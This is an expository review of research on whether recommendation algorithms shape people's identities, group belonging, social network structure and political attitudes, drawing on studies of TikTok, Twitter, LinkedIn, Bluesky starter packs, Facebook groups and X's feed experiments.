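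Ellis's interviews also can't show how often the feed is right, because he spoke only to LGBTQ+ people. That made sense for his purpose, which was to learn how they live with these systems. But suppose an app starts showing videos about gay life to 1,000 users who think of themselves as straight, because they lingered on one or two. A year later, 100 of them have come out, and 900 have concluded that they just liked the jokes. If a researcher then interviews 20 LGBTQ+ adults, all of them may come from the 100, and the algorithm will seem to have been right every time. An estimate of its accuracy would also have to include people like the other 900.

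The same sample could also hide the opposite effect. If the videos persuaded some people to adopt an identity they would not otherwise have adopted, those people would probably also say that the app had known. To tell them apart from the rest, researchers would need to ask people how they see themselves before the videos arrive, randomly vary who receives them, and follow up with those who later drop the label.

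In *Coming Out through Algorithms*, Heggestad argues that the many personal essays and articles with titles such as "TikTok Made Me Gay" give the algorithm too much credit and neglect other influences. A full account would also include friends, earlier crushes, and the people who make the videos.

A feed may also discover one part of an identity and help to create another. Hacking separated the existence of a condition from the existence of a way to live with it, and a similar distinction applies here. A woman may have been attracted to other women before she joined TikTok, but her words for it, her jokes about it and her idea of a life with it may come largely from the videos. The feed would then have detected her attraction and helped to create her way of living with it. Brown argues that recommenders can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, and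 this could be valuable even when the feed misclassifies them.

### Sports fans over six months

*Algorithmic fandom in the age of AI* (Wang, 2026) followed 1,200 members of 60 digital sports communities in China, who used apps such as the NBA's and Strava. To help show which changes came first, the study asked them the same questions four times, about eight weeks apart. At the end, 1,012 of them were still taking part.

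Wang uses the term "algorithmic identity mirroring" for the feeling that what a platform selects reflects who one is. Wang hypothesises that fans who have this feeling will later find that being a fan fits better with the rest of their online self. This should lead them to feel more accepted in their fan community, and then more able to take part and be valued in such communities.

Each link in the chain is a comparison over time. Two fans in the same community might give the same first-round answers about how well fandom fits with the rest of their online self, but one feels more recognised by the app. The first link holds if she tends to report a better fit eight weeks later. Wang found all three links after allowing for age, gender and whether the fans saw themselves as belonging to a marginalised group.

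This is better evidence than a single survey, because differences at the start cannot simply reappear later as apparent effects. It still does not show that feeling recognised caused anything. For example, a man might start going to matches with his cousin and watch more clips as a result. The app would fit him better in January, and the team would be a bigger part of his life by March, but both changes would have come from the outings with his cousin. Wang also tested the reverse order and found significant associations there too, so people who feel that they belong may come to feel more recognised. The article therefore describes its results as associations, not causal effects.

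The design is even less suited to testing whether a recommender created a group. Wang recruited, partly through fan groups, people already taking part in digital sports, and half had been members of their community for at least two years when the study began. The study also did not record what the apps had shown participants. At most, the feeling of recognition could have strengthened an attachment that was already there.

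Wang also found a difference between recognition by an app and acceptance by people. About a third of the fans said they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group, and these fans later felt less included than others. In communities whose members felt they had more say in how the algorithm worked, the link between recognition and online identity was slightly stronger, but the disadvantaged fans felt no more included.

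### Users who disagree with the feed

People try to change how a recommender seems to categorize them, as well as accepting or rejecting it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants received different information about how an algorithm worked and whether it would produce personal recommendations for them. Participants behaved differently depending on what they were told, including older people, who have a reputation for naivety about such systems. In a survey afterwards, people said they also adapted their behavior on the platforms they normally used, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide things from it.

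A person who deliberately trains her feed already has an idea of who she is, or at least of how she wants the app to classify her. Suppose a man skips every football video for a month because he wants to become someone who watches documentaries. By the end, the app will classify him as a documentary lover, and he may find the description strikingly accurate. An observer who saw only his viewing data would not know that he had shaped this classification on purpose.

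Other people resist more quietly. The teenagers who saw their feeds as mirrors scrolled past videos that did not fit their self-image. Some of Ellis's participants kept several accounts, or watched without liking anything, so that their screens would reveal less about them in public. The person whom a music app had classified as unlikely to enjoy Latin music disagreed because they were Latin. In each case, people trusted another source of knowledge about themselves over the machine's version.

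People can also resist together. *Making Sense of Audience Change* cites a study of Xiaohongshu by Wan and colleagues, who analysed 5,800 posts and interviewed 24 users. Women on the platform had begun adding hashtags such as "Baby Supplemental Food" to their posts because they expected the recommender to show such posts to fewer men. They were tired of harassment and found the blocking and reporting tools inadequate. As the hashtags became better known, the women had to change their tactics.

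These women knew what the category was supposed to mean and used it for something else. If they came to feel like a group, it would be partly because they shared a way to trick the platform's sorting. A researcher who took the hashtag literally would have mistaken them for a group of parents. The sorting still mattered because the trick depended on it.

*Making Sense of Audience Change* examines an argument from June 2026, when Xiaohongshu opened a World Cup channel and many users believed it was trying to attract men. In 70 comments, people named a cause of the change and also suggested or took some action. Those who blamed the algorithm mostly turned to technical remedies, while those who blamed other people more often enforced norms or tried to teach newcomers how to behave. The commenters disagreed about whether gender should decide who belonged. They were arguing about who "we" were,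 and people rarely argue about that when a category has only been assigned to them.

### From "I am like that" to "we"

The people in the watch experiment came to see themselves as more sophisticated, but a person can do that without feeling attached to anyone else. The researchers did not ask whether they felt any bond with others who had received the same advert. In Tajfel's experiments, the boys favoured members of their own group when dividing money, but this does not show whether being in the group became part of how they saw themselves after the experiment.

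People can feel more or less similar to their group without changing how much they favour it. When Yang and Dunham made it obvious that the groups were arbitrary, the children felt less similar to the other members of their colour, but were still just as likely to give them the extra sticker. On TikTok, a man might start calling himself an outdoors person after months of hiking videos, but feel no more inclined to help a stranded hiker than anybody else.

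Researchers could test this by combining Summers's and Tajfel's methods. They would tell some people that an analysis of their viewing placed them among outdoors people, and show others the same videos without that message. Both groups would then rate how outdoorsy they were and divide some money between two strangers, one of whom had been labeled an outdoors person. If the message raised the ratings but people still divided the money equally, it would have changed how they described themselves but not how they treated others with the same label. The researchers could repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

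Experiments with repeated contact suggest that attachment may depend heavily on what people do after they learn the label. Durrheim and colleagues cite a study by Dorrough and others in which members of two existing groups played a game that rewards cooperation, ten rounds with different members of their own group and ten with members of the other. Players showed no favouritism in the first round. It grew as they dealt with more people, as did their expectation that members of their own group would cooperate in return. In Durrheim and colleagues' own two studies, favouritism could also shrink over time, depending on how the groups stood towards each other at the start. A woman watching strangers' videos has no such dealings with the other viewers until she comments, follows someone or joins a group.

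## Do friend and group suggestions change who is connected to whom?

A user who accepts an app's suggestion to follow someone may be connecting to a person they had never heard of. Whether many such suggestions change the shape of a network depends on which connections they add and which ones people would have made anyway.

Only Dora and Hana's friendship connects the two rings of four friends. A program that ranks suggestions by mutual friends first suggests the four missing friendships within the rings. If everyone accepts, nobody loses a friend, but the share of friendships that cross between the rings falls from 1 in 9 to 1 in 13, and modularity rises slightly, to 0.42.

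The next round has the opposite effect. Everyone now knows everyone in their own ring, so the program can only suggest Hana's three friends to Dora and Dora's three friends to Hana. If all six ties form, 7 of the 19 ties connect the two rings, and the modularity of the rings drops to 0.13. A real platform is unlikely to run out of suggestions within a group, because most people have far more friends of friends than they will ever add.

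The example simplifies by assuming that everyone accepts the suggestions and that nobody would have made these friends without the program. But Eli and Gus have two friends in common and might well have met at Dora's birthday party, so the suggestion may only have started their friendship a few weeks earlier. The example also assumes that friendships take no time to maintain. If Dora sees so much of Fay that she loses touch with Hana, the rings will separate completely.

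### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions on 30 July 2010 and gave them to all users within about a week. For *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) treated the launch as a natural experiment, meaning a change whose timing had little to do with anything else that could affect the outcome. They compared the weeks before and after it:

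| New follows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Share linking people who already had a contact in common | 72% | 75% |
| Contacts in common (median) | 5 | 7 |
| Share that the other person returned at some point | 38% | 36% |
| Share going to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |

The second and third rows show a small change in the same direction as the first round in the rings. Nearly three-quarters of new follows already linked people with a contact in common, so the feature mostly added ties of the kind Twitter users were making anyway.

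The changes in the last two rows have more to do with famous accounts than with friends. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers began to gain followers about 50 per cent faster, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them roughly 15 per cent faster. Famous people seldom follow their fans back, which explains the drop in returned follows.

Su and colleagues show that suggestions can speed up the growth of popular accounts most, even if the program does not favour them. Suppose it picks at random one of the accounts a user follows, and then one of the accounts that this account follows. In a random network, its chance of landing on a given person is close to that person's share of all follows, so someone with ten times as many followers gets about ten times as many suggestions. If users accept a fixed proportion of suggestions, every account grows by the same extra percentage, say 0.05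 per cent a day. But accounts with over a million followers had been growing by about 0.1 per cent a day, compared with 0.3 per cent for those with 100 to 1,000. The extra 0.05 percentage points would therefore raise the larger accounts' growth rate by a half and the smaller accounts' by a sixth. In later data, from 2015, users were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion of one of the most popular accounts.

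The study has no control group, and some of the extra follows would probably have happened later anyway. Without personal suggestions, users might also have turned to general lists of people worth following, which could have favoured celebrities even more. The 2010 figures are good evidence that suggestions create ties quickly, but weaker evidence of their effect on the network years later.

### Random suggestions for newcomers and job seekers

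Twitter's later experiment did have a control group. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) varied the suggestions shown to about 500,000 people who joined in 2016. Twitter's program found dozens of accounts to suggest to each person and grouped those with similar followers into clusters. Some newcomers saw 20 accounts from one cluster, some saw 10 from each of two, and others saw 7, 7 and 6 from three. The control group saw Twitter's usual list.

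About 2 per cent of the newcomers followed exactly the 20 accounts at the top of the list. In this group, the accounts people followed had an average similarity of 0.084 for those who saw one cluster and 0.051 for those who saw three, and the gap persisted. Among newcomers who followed 30 accounts, the three versions made little difference, because these people had mixed Twitter's suggestions with their own choices.

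Su and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a more varied network makes people stay on Twitter. In ordinary Twitter data, users with varied networks were more likely to be active three months later. In the experiment, the three versions made no measurable difference to whether people were still active, or to how much they posted and liked in their first month. People who build varied networks therefore seem to differ in other ways from people who don't. The researchers did not ask anyone about belonging. But if joining a close-knit circle had quickly made newcomers feel at home, one might expect them to have stayed longer, and they did not.

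LinkedIn, the professional network, ran much larger experiments with its People You May Know feature. In 2015 and 2019 it randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of the feature. Some versions suggested more people with many mutual contacts, and others suggested more people with few. One way to measure the strength of a tie between two people is to divide the number of contacts they share by the number of people at least one of them knows, not counting each other. If Dora befriends Fay, they share two of their three other friends, so their tie scores 0.67. Dora's tie to Hana scores 0.

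Some versions led members to add more weak ties and others fewer, and one reduced weak ties while leaving the total number of ties about the same. The first round in the rings is therefore not inevitable, since a platform can choose whether its suggestions mostly fill in existing circles or connect different ones. Other experimenters have rewired small networks to make people cooperate more.

LinkedIn's suggestions also affected people's careers. In the 2015 experiment, a tie counted as having passed on a job if one member joined a company where the other had reported working at least a year earlier, and they had been connected for at least a year by then. The chance of this rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten and then fell, so moderately weak ties helped most. In the plain correlations, strong ties had looked more useful. The different versions of the suggestions did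 not considerably change how much members posted, commented or sent private messages. A contact may help someone find a job without the two feeling that they belong to a group together.

### Lists that users make for each other

Bluesky, a network much like Twitter, lets any user make a "starter pack", a named list of up to 150 accounts that others can follow with one click. People choose the accounts, so starter packs show how suggestions can affect who connects to whom when no algorithm decides who belongs together.

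Suggestions can greatly change who is connected to whom. On Bluesky, users can share "starter packs", which are lists of accounts that others can follow all at once. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, examined all 25 million Bluesky users at the end of 2024, six months after packs were introduced. Bluesky does not record when somebody uses a pack, so they looked for bursts of follows that matched a pack's members. By this count, packs accounted for 309 million follows, a fifth of the total, and for 43 per cent of a day's follows at their peak. About 94 per cent of these follows remained at the end of the year, though many were only weeks old. Only 4.4 per cent of users had ever followed a whole pack.

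Balduf and colleagues matched pack members with similar accounts outside packs. Four weeks after being added, members had received 85 per cent more new followers than their matches and had written 60 per cent more posts. The matching used follower counts, account age, past posts and similar data, but only from Bluesky. A well-known journalist who had just moved from X would therefore look like any other newcomer, even though their fame would attract both followers and people making packs. The finding that packs have some effect would hold even if a hidden difference tripled the odds of being added, but the size of the effect is less certain.

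The researchers also deleted all the pack follows from their copy of the network. Before the deletion, 16.61 million accounts belonged to one large component, a set in which a chain of follows leads from any account to any other. The deletion reduced this component to 16.58 million accounts. The researchers conclude that packs tighten existing communities instead of connecting different ones, and might therefore worsen echo chambers.

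This conclusion doesn't follow, because a single tie can join two communities into one component. Dora and Hana's friendship already joins the two rings, so adding ten more friendships between the rings and then deleting those ten wouldn't change the number of components. To test the conclusion, researchers would have to divide the network into communities and compare the share of pack follows that cross between communities with the share of other follows that do.

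*Who Belongs Together?* (Adleyba and Varol, 2026) gives stronger evidence that packs often match existing circles. Its sample was 2,718 packs containing about 145,000 accounts, and at least five people had joined through each pack. Members of the same pack posted about more similar things than other accounts on the same broad topic, and they returned each other's follows more often than those of outsiders. In most topics, members were even more likely to follow the pack's creator.

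Even so, in the typical pack, people who followed at least five members followed, on average, only about a fifth of the pack. A pack can therefore introduce people to many accounts they don't already follow, even when its members have much in common.

Adleyba and Varol can't tell whether the ties among a pack's members formed before or after the pack was made. Suppose a botanist lists 40 colleagues who have known each other for years. The pack then reflects an existing group, and if 30 of them go on to follow the other ten for the first time, it also strengthens that group. If the 40 were instead strangers who all liked mosses, and they organise a field trip a year later, the pack has helped create a group. All three packs could look the same in a single snapshot, so the researchers suggest comparing who follows whom before and after people are added.

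People can also be put on a public list without agreeing to belong to the group. Balduf and colleagues found complaints from people added to packs this way, who worried that new followers would expect posts on the pack's subject. Some users treated packs as lists of people to block or harass. The members of such a pack share a name and possibly an enemy, which might give them a reason to band together that the pack's maker did not intend.

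### When suggestions make a minority less visible

Researchers outside a platform can't easily run its suggestions for years under different conditions, so they often simulate them. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) built networks of 1,000 accounts, usually with 700 in a majority and 300 in a minority. They gave each group a *homophily* setting from 0 to 1. Members prefer to follow their own group if its setting is above 0.5, and the other group if it is below.

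When the simulation builds a network, the chance that one account follows another is proportional to the second account's number of followers multiplied by the first account's preference for the second's group. If that preference is 0.8 for its own group and 0.2 for the other, an account in its own group with 10 followers gets a weight of 10 × 0.8 = 8. An account in the other group can make up for the lower preference by being more popular, but it needs 40 followers to get the same weight (40 × 0.2 = 8).

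The researchers then used five algorithms to suggest accounts to follow. Three search along existing ties. One takes random walks that keep restarting from the user, another is Twitter's Who to Follow method, and the third counts two-step paths to friends of friends. The other two look for similar accounts. One suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user, and the other, Node2Vec, gives each account an embedding based on its place in the network and suggests the account whose embedding is nearest to the user's. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top suggestion and dropped one of its existing follows at random, so the total number of follows stayed constant.

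All five algorithms made the networks more tightly knit, and all except Node2Vec gave a larger share of followers to accounts that were already popular. Both tendencies also appear in Twitter's 2010 data, which gives the simulation some support. The effect on the minority's visibility depended on whom the two groups had preferred at the start. Visibility here means the minority's share of the most important tenth of accounts, ranked by a score in which a follow from an important account counts for more.

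| Preferences at the start | Three algorithms that search along ties | Two algorithms that look for similar accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups prefer the other | Minority loses visibility | Minority loses visibility |
| Only one group prefers its own | Little change | Suggesting people with the same follows can sharply reduce the visibility of a minority that prefers its own |
| Both prefer their own equally strongly | Minority loses visibility | Groups become more closed, and larger minorities gain visibility |
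| Both prefer their own, the minority more strongly | Minority can gain visibility | Groups become more closed |

Some minorities gained more ties among themselves but still lost visibility. A stabilising effect can therefore have mixed results for a group, which may become more closed and less visible to outsiders.

The simulated users accept a suggestion in every round and meet people only through suggestions, so the changes are probably larger and faster than they would be on a real platform. Ferrara and colleagues did not test their results on real networks. The table is most useful as a warning that the same program can help a minority in one network and harm it in another.

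In simulations for *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of ties per person more equal, but in the long term made it much less equal. An evaluation that lasts a few weeks could therefore get even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. The effects could also persist after the suggestions stopped, partly because the added ties had changed how people later met each other. For example, if a program introduces Dora to Ivo, Eli may later meet Ivo through Dora without any suggestion.

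### From ties to opinions

Suggesting friends based on mutual contacts may help divide people politically, even if the program uses no information about their politics. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization* (2021) presents a model in which suggesting people with many shared contacts produces well-defined communities, whose opinions then move apart, even though nobody chooses friends by opinion. If the model assumes that some people become more moderate when they meet the other side and others become more extreme, suggesting people with few shared contacts moderates opinions overall. The results therefore depend as much on some of the model's assumptions about how people react as on the program. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) examines suggestions based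 on similarity in both opinions and connections.

Other models let people drop friends who disagree with them. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) compares two ways of replacing those friends. People either connect with anyone who shares their opinion or choose only from friends of friends, as they would with mutual-friend suggestions. The second way produces more polarisation and breaks the network into many small groups instead of the usual two. If there are only two opinions, some of these groups must share an opinion despite having no contact with each other. An observer might assume they hold different beliefs, but they differ only in whom their members happened to know.

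Pandey and Sayama (2024), in *Effect of recommending users and opinions on the network connectivity*, use a model to compare suggesting other users with showing opinions. In three of their four settings, showing opinions led to lower modularity, even when the opinions were close to the user's own. Suggesting users led to high modularity, even when the suggested users were those who thought most differently. But this result follows largely from the model's design, in which a suggested user changes the strength of someone's ties but not their ideas, whereas an opinion can change both. On a real platform, someone who follows a new person usually sees that person's posts as well.

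Models of this kind give conflicting results because they make different psychological assumptions. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, which reviews them, cites work by Mäs and Bischofberger in which the effect of personalisation on polarisation depended largely on how opinions were assumed to change. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) started from real Twitter networks and found that some ways of suggesting accounts increased polarisation and others reduced it, but they still had to assume a rule for how opinions spread, so their results do not settle the question either.

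### How people joined extremist groups on Facebook

Joining a Facebook group involves a person more than following an account does, because the group has a name, members and usually a discussion. Facebook also suggests groups, and the best-known figure on the effect comes from internal research. In 2016, Monica Lee, a sociologist working as a researcher at Facebook, found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small number of very active users had an outsized influence on them. According to the news site TNW, Lee also found that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came from the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

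The 64 per cent figure is a share of joins, but journalists have reported it as a share of people. The Verge's *Facebook reportedly ignored its own research showing algorithms divided users* says that 64 per cent of people who joined an extremist group "only did so because" the algorithm had recommended it. Suppose nine people each join one extremist group through a link from a friend, and a tenth joins 16 that Facebook suggested. Facebook's tools then account for 16 of 25 joins, which is 64 per cent, but for only one person in ten. If a few users in these groups are very active, the share of joins could be very different from the share of people.

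The word "only" is also wrong, because some people who joined through a suggestion would have found the group by searching or through a friend. Other people may have seen a suggestion without clicking it and searched for the group a week later, and a count of clicks would miss them. Su, Sharma and Goel avoided counting clicks on Twitter's suggestions for both of these reasons. Facebook's percentage could therefore be higher or lower than the share of joins that the tools caused.

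The 64 per cent figure also lacks a comparison. If the same tools led to 64 per cent of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was promoting groups in general, and extremist ones benefited along with the rest. If they led to 20 per cent, the tools were helping extremist groups in particular. The figure doesn't measure what happened after people joined, such as whether they read anything, made friends or came to think of the other members as "us".

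The groups already existed when Facebook suggested them, so in most cases the suggestions can at most have helped them grow. But growth can change what a group is. If 20 friends start a group and suggestions bring in 20,000 strangers, the founders are a tiny part of the group, and the strangers might never have gathered without the suggestions. Finding out whether this happened would require a history of particular groups, including who kept posting and who left.

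When the figure became public in 2020, Facebook replied that it had "learned a lot since 2016" and had since built a team to deal with such problems. Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook* reports that the company said it would stop recommending political groups, and adds that some would probably slip through. Such a change lets Facebook test whether people would have joined these groups without suggestions, which its 2016 figure could not show. It could compare the number of people joining political groups before and after the change, using groups on other subjects to account for general trends. If joins fell by much less than the share that had come through suggestions, many people were finding the groups in other ways.

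## Do ranked feeds change which political camp people follow?

A feed can lead people to follow new accounts without suggesting that they do so. If a user of X keeps seeing entertaining posts by a stranger, she may follow the stranger, and she will then see those posts because she chose to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether this happens with political accounts, and whether it changes what people think and which party they feel close to.

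### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X users can choose between two feeds. In 2023 the "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, ranked everything with an algorithm, and hid some posts. That summer Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment without X's involvement. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed surveys both before and after this period.

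About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed and about 3,800 the default algorithmic one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They compared chronological users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off, and algorithmic users who switched it off with those who left it on.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ. An effect of 0.18 is less than a fifth of that spread.

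| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Following liberal activists | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Finding the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
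| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the last column. In the middle column, it could easily explain only the figures for liberal activists and partisanship. As an example of the other effects, 25 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on found the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

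Opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

### Why switching it off changed so little

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had larger shares of posts from political activists (27 per cent, compared with 22) and of conservative posts of all kinds (17 per cent, compared with 15).

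The algorithm promoted liberal and conservative activists about equally, adding roughly three percentage points for each. But people who switched it on followed additional conservative activists and no additional liberal ones, so exposure alone can't explain whom they followed. They may have been more selective about liberal activists, or the people who liked liberal activists may already have been following them.

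The new follows also changed the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on had 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not, an increase of 60 per cent. The true difference could plausibly be between 3 and 15 points. The range is wide because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most participants had started on the algorithmic feed. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference.

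A modest change in follows can produce a 60 per cent rise because some accounts post far more than others. Suppose a man follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm shows him three activists who each post 20 times a day. If he follows all three, they make up 3 per cent of the accounts he follows but supply 60 of the 160 daily posts in his chronological feed. If he then switches the algorithm off, he can still see mostly the same politics.

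Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off had no political effect. Long-time users had already followed the accounts it had shown them, and they kept following those accounts.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The evidence that follows persist after switching off comes from different people than the evidence that switching on leads to new follows, and the two groups differed somewhat from the start. Chronological users were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. When the researchers reweighted the data to match the groups on such traits, the asymmetry remained. But choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and people who like to control what they see may also react differently to an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that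 they cannot rule this out.

People can also keep a new opinion, such as one about Ukraine, after their feed stops showing them posts that support it. To separate these explanations, researchers could switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, remove the newly followed accounts for a randomly chosen half, and then switch everyone back. If the new opinions faded only in that half, the follows were sustaining them. If the opinions lasted equally in both halves, they no longer depended on those accounts.

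### New follows, same party

Switching the algorithm on did not measurably change participants' party affiliation or their feelings about the two parties. The estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, judging from the reported p-value. An effect as large as the one on policy priorities would therefore almost certainly have shown up.

People followed new political accounts and changed some of their opinions, but gave much the same answers when asked which party they identified with. Sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), concludes that political priorities can change without party identities changing.

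The null result also limits how we can interpret the new follows. A Republican who starts following another conservative activist has added an account from his own camp. An independent who does the same may be moving towards that camp, or may just find the activist funny. Nothing in the results suggests that the algorithm led many people to switch camps.

Seven weeks may be too short to change a party attachment that many people have had since their youth. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what years on the algorithmic feed would do, or how the feed would affect a 16-year-old who has never identified with a party.

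### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier evidence comes from the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, with more than 20,000 people on each platform, they replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) summarises the result as a change in what people saw but no measurable change in several political attitudes. People with chronological feeds also used the platforms less.

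*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. Most of what American adults saw on Facebook came from politically like-minded friends, or from pages and groups with like-minded audiences. Researchers reduced such posts by about a third for some users. These users also saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

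Both Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had already used Facebook's algorithm, often for years. The closest comparison on X is switching the algorithm off, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes, so the Meta and X results agree where they can be compared. Meta's experiments did not test what happens when someone switches from a chronological feed to a ranked one. This gap weakens the conclusion many people drew from them, that feed algorithms have little political effect.

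Like-mindedness on Facebook mirrors the way people choose friends offline, so much of it would exist without ranking. On X, people can more easily follow strangers for their politics alone, which could give an algorithm more opportunity to change whom they follow.

### A random feed for two million people

If switching off the algorithm failed to change attitudes only because people kept the accounts they had followed while it was on, then switching it off should change attitudes on a platform where people hardly follow anyone. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, comes close to testing this through an experiment with an Indian app that she calls TipTop, which resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Its users typically don't follow each other, and they share its posts mainly through other apps, such as WhatsApp.

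For 2 million randomly chosen users, the app replaced the personalised feed with randomly picked posts. Another 6 million kept the usual algorithm. Kalra was mainly interested in "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts, especially those that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27 per cent fewer of them.

They also spent 35 per cent less time on the app. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts cut their use more than others, and reported spending more time on other platforms. Users shared 20 per cent fewer toxic posts, but the number they saw fell by more. When they came across a toxic post, they were 18 per cent more likely than before to share it.

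Among users who had seen very little toxic content before the experiment, those given randomly selected posts saw about 13 toxic posts in the month, compared with 10 for those who kept the algorithm. The users with random feeds did not start sharing more toxic posts. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drove most of their behaviour.

In a survey of over 8,000 users, political attitudes were indistinguishable between users of the two feeds, and Kalra could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points. TipTop's users followed too few accounts to preserve their old feed, so follows cannot explain this result. Switching off an algorithm can therefore leave attitudes unchanged for other reasons. Attitudes may be slow to change, people may find similar posts elsewhere, or the posts may never have shaped their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation may still hold for X.

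### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

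The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points, because the slanted recommendations offered more videos from one side.

The effect on opinions was small or absent. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05 in one of the three experiments, and almost no other effect was distinguishable from zero. Attitudes towards the parties did not clearly change either. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the sequence of videos and made it increasingly extreme for some people, but this didn't substantially change opinions either.

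The videos themselves could persuade people. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a liberal one, and this effect was larger than any effect of the slanted recommendations. The change from two matching videos to three was probably too small to add much to this effect.

Liu and colleagues stress that their participants watched for about 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't show the effects of months of viewing. They show even less about ties between people. Participants could like, dislike or save a video, but none of these actions connected them to its creator, and they stopped using the site when the session ended. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation, by contrast, depends on follows that continue to affect what people see for weeks.

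### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that reranking feeds changed how people felt about the other party. The experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, involved 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an average feed.

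After three days without changes, the researchers altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the person's politics, which increased exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants then rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years' rise in hostility between American parties. But the margins of error are wide, running from nearly zero to more than 4 degrees. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

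This seems to conflict with Gauthier and colleagues' null result, since switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed also exposes people to more hostility. Several differences could account for it:

- Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party. Affective polarisation is the gap between feelings towards the two parties, and Gauthier and colleagues combined it with partisanship in a single measure.
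- The extension changed one kind of post and left the rest of the feed alone. Switching X's algorithm on also brought more entertainment and less news, whose effects might offset each other.
- Piccardi and colleagues selected people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds and studied them a few months before a presidential election. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment took place in the summer of 2023.
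- People may react to a more hostile feed in the first week and be used to it by the seventh.

The last explanation would be easy to test by running the extension for two months and asking the same question every week.

### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | People and duration | Change to the feed | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | More than 20,000 on each, three months | Ranking switched off | No measurable change |
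| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | About 23,000, three months | Fewer like-minded sources | No measurable change |
| Kalra | 8 million, one month | Random posts | No measurable change |
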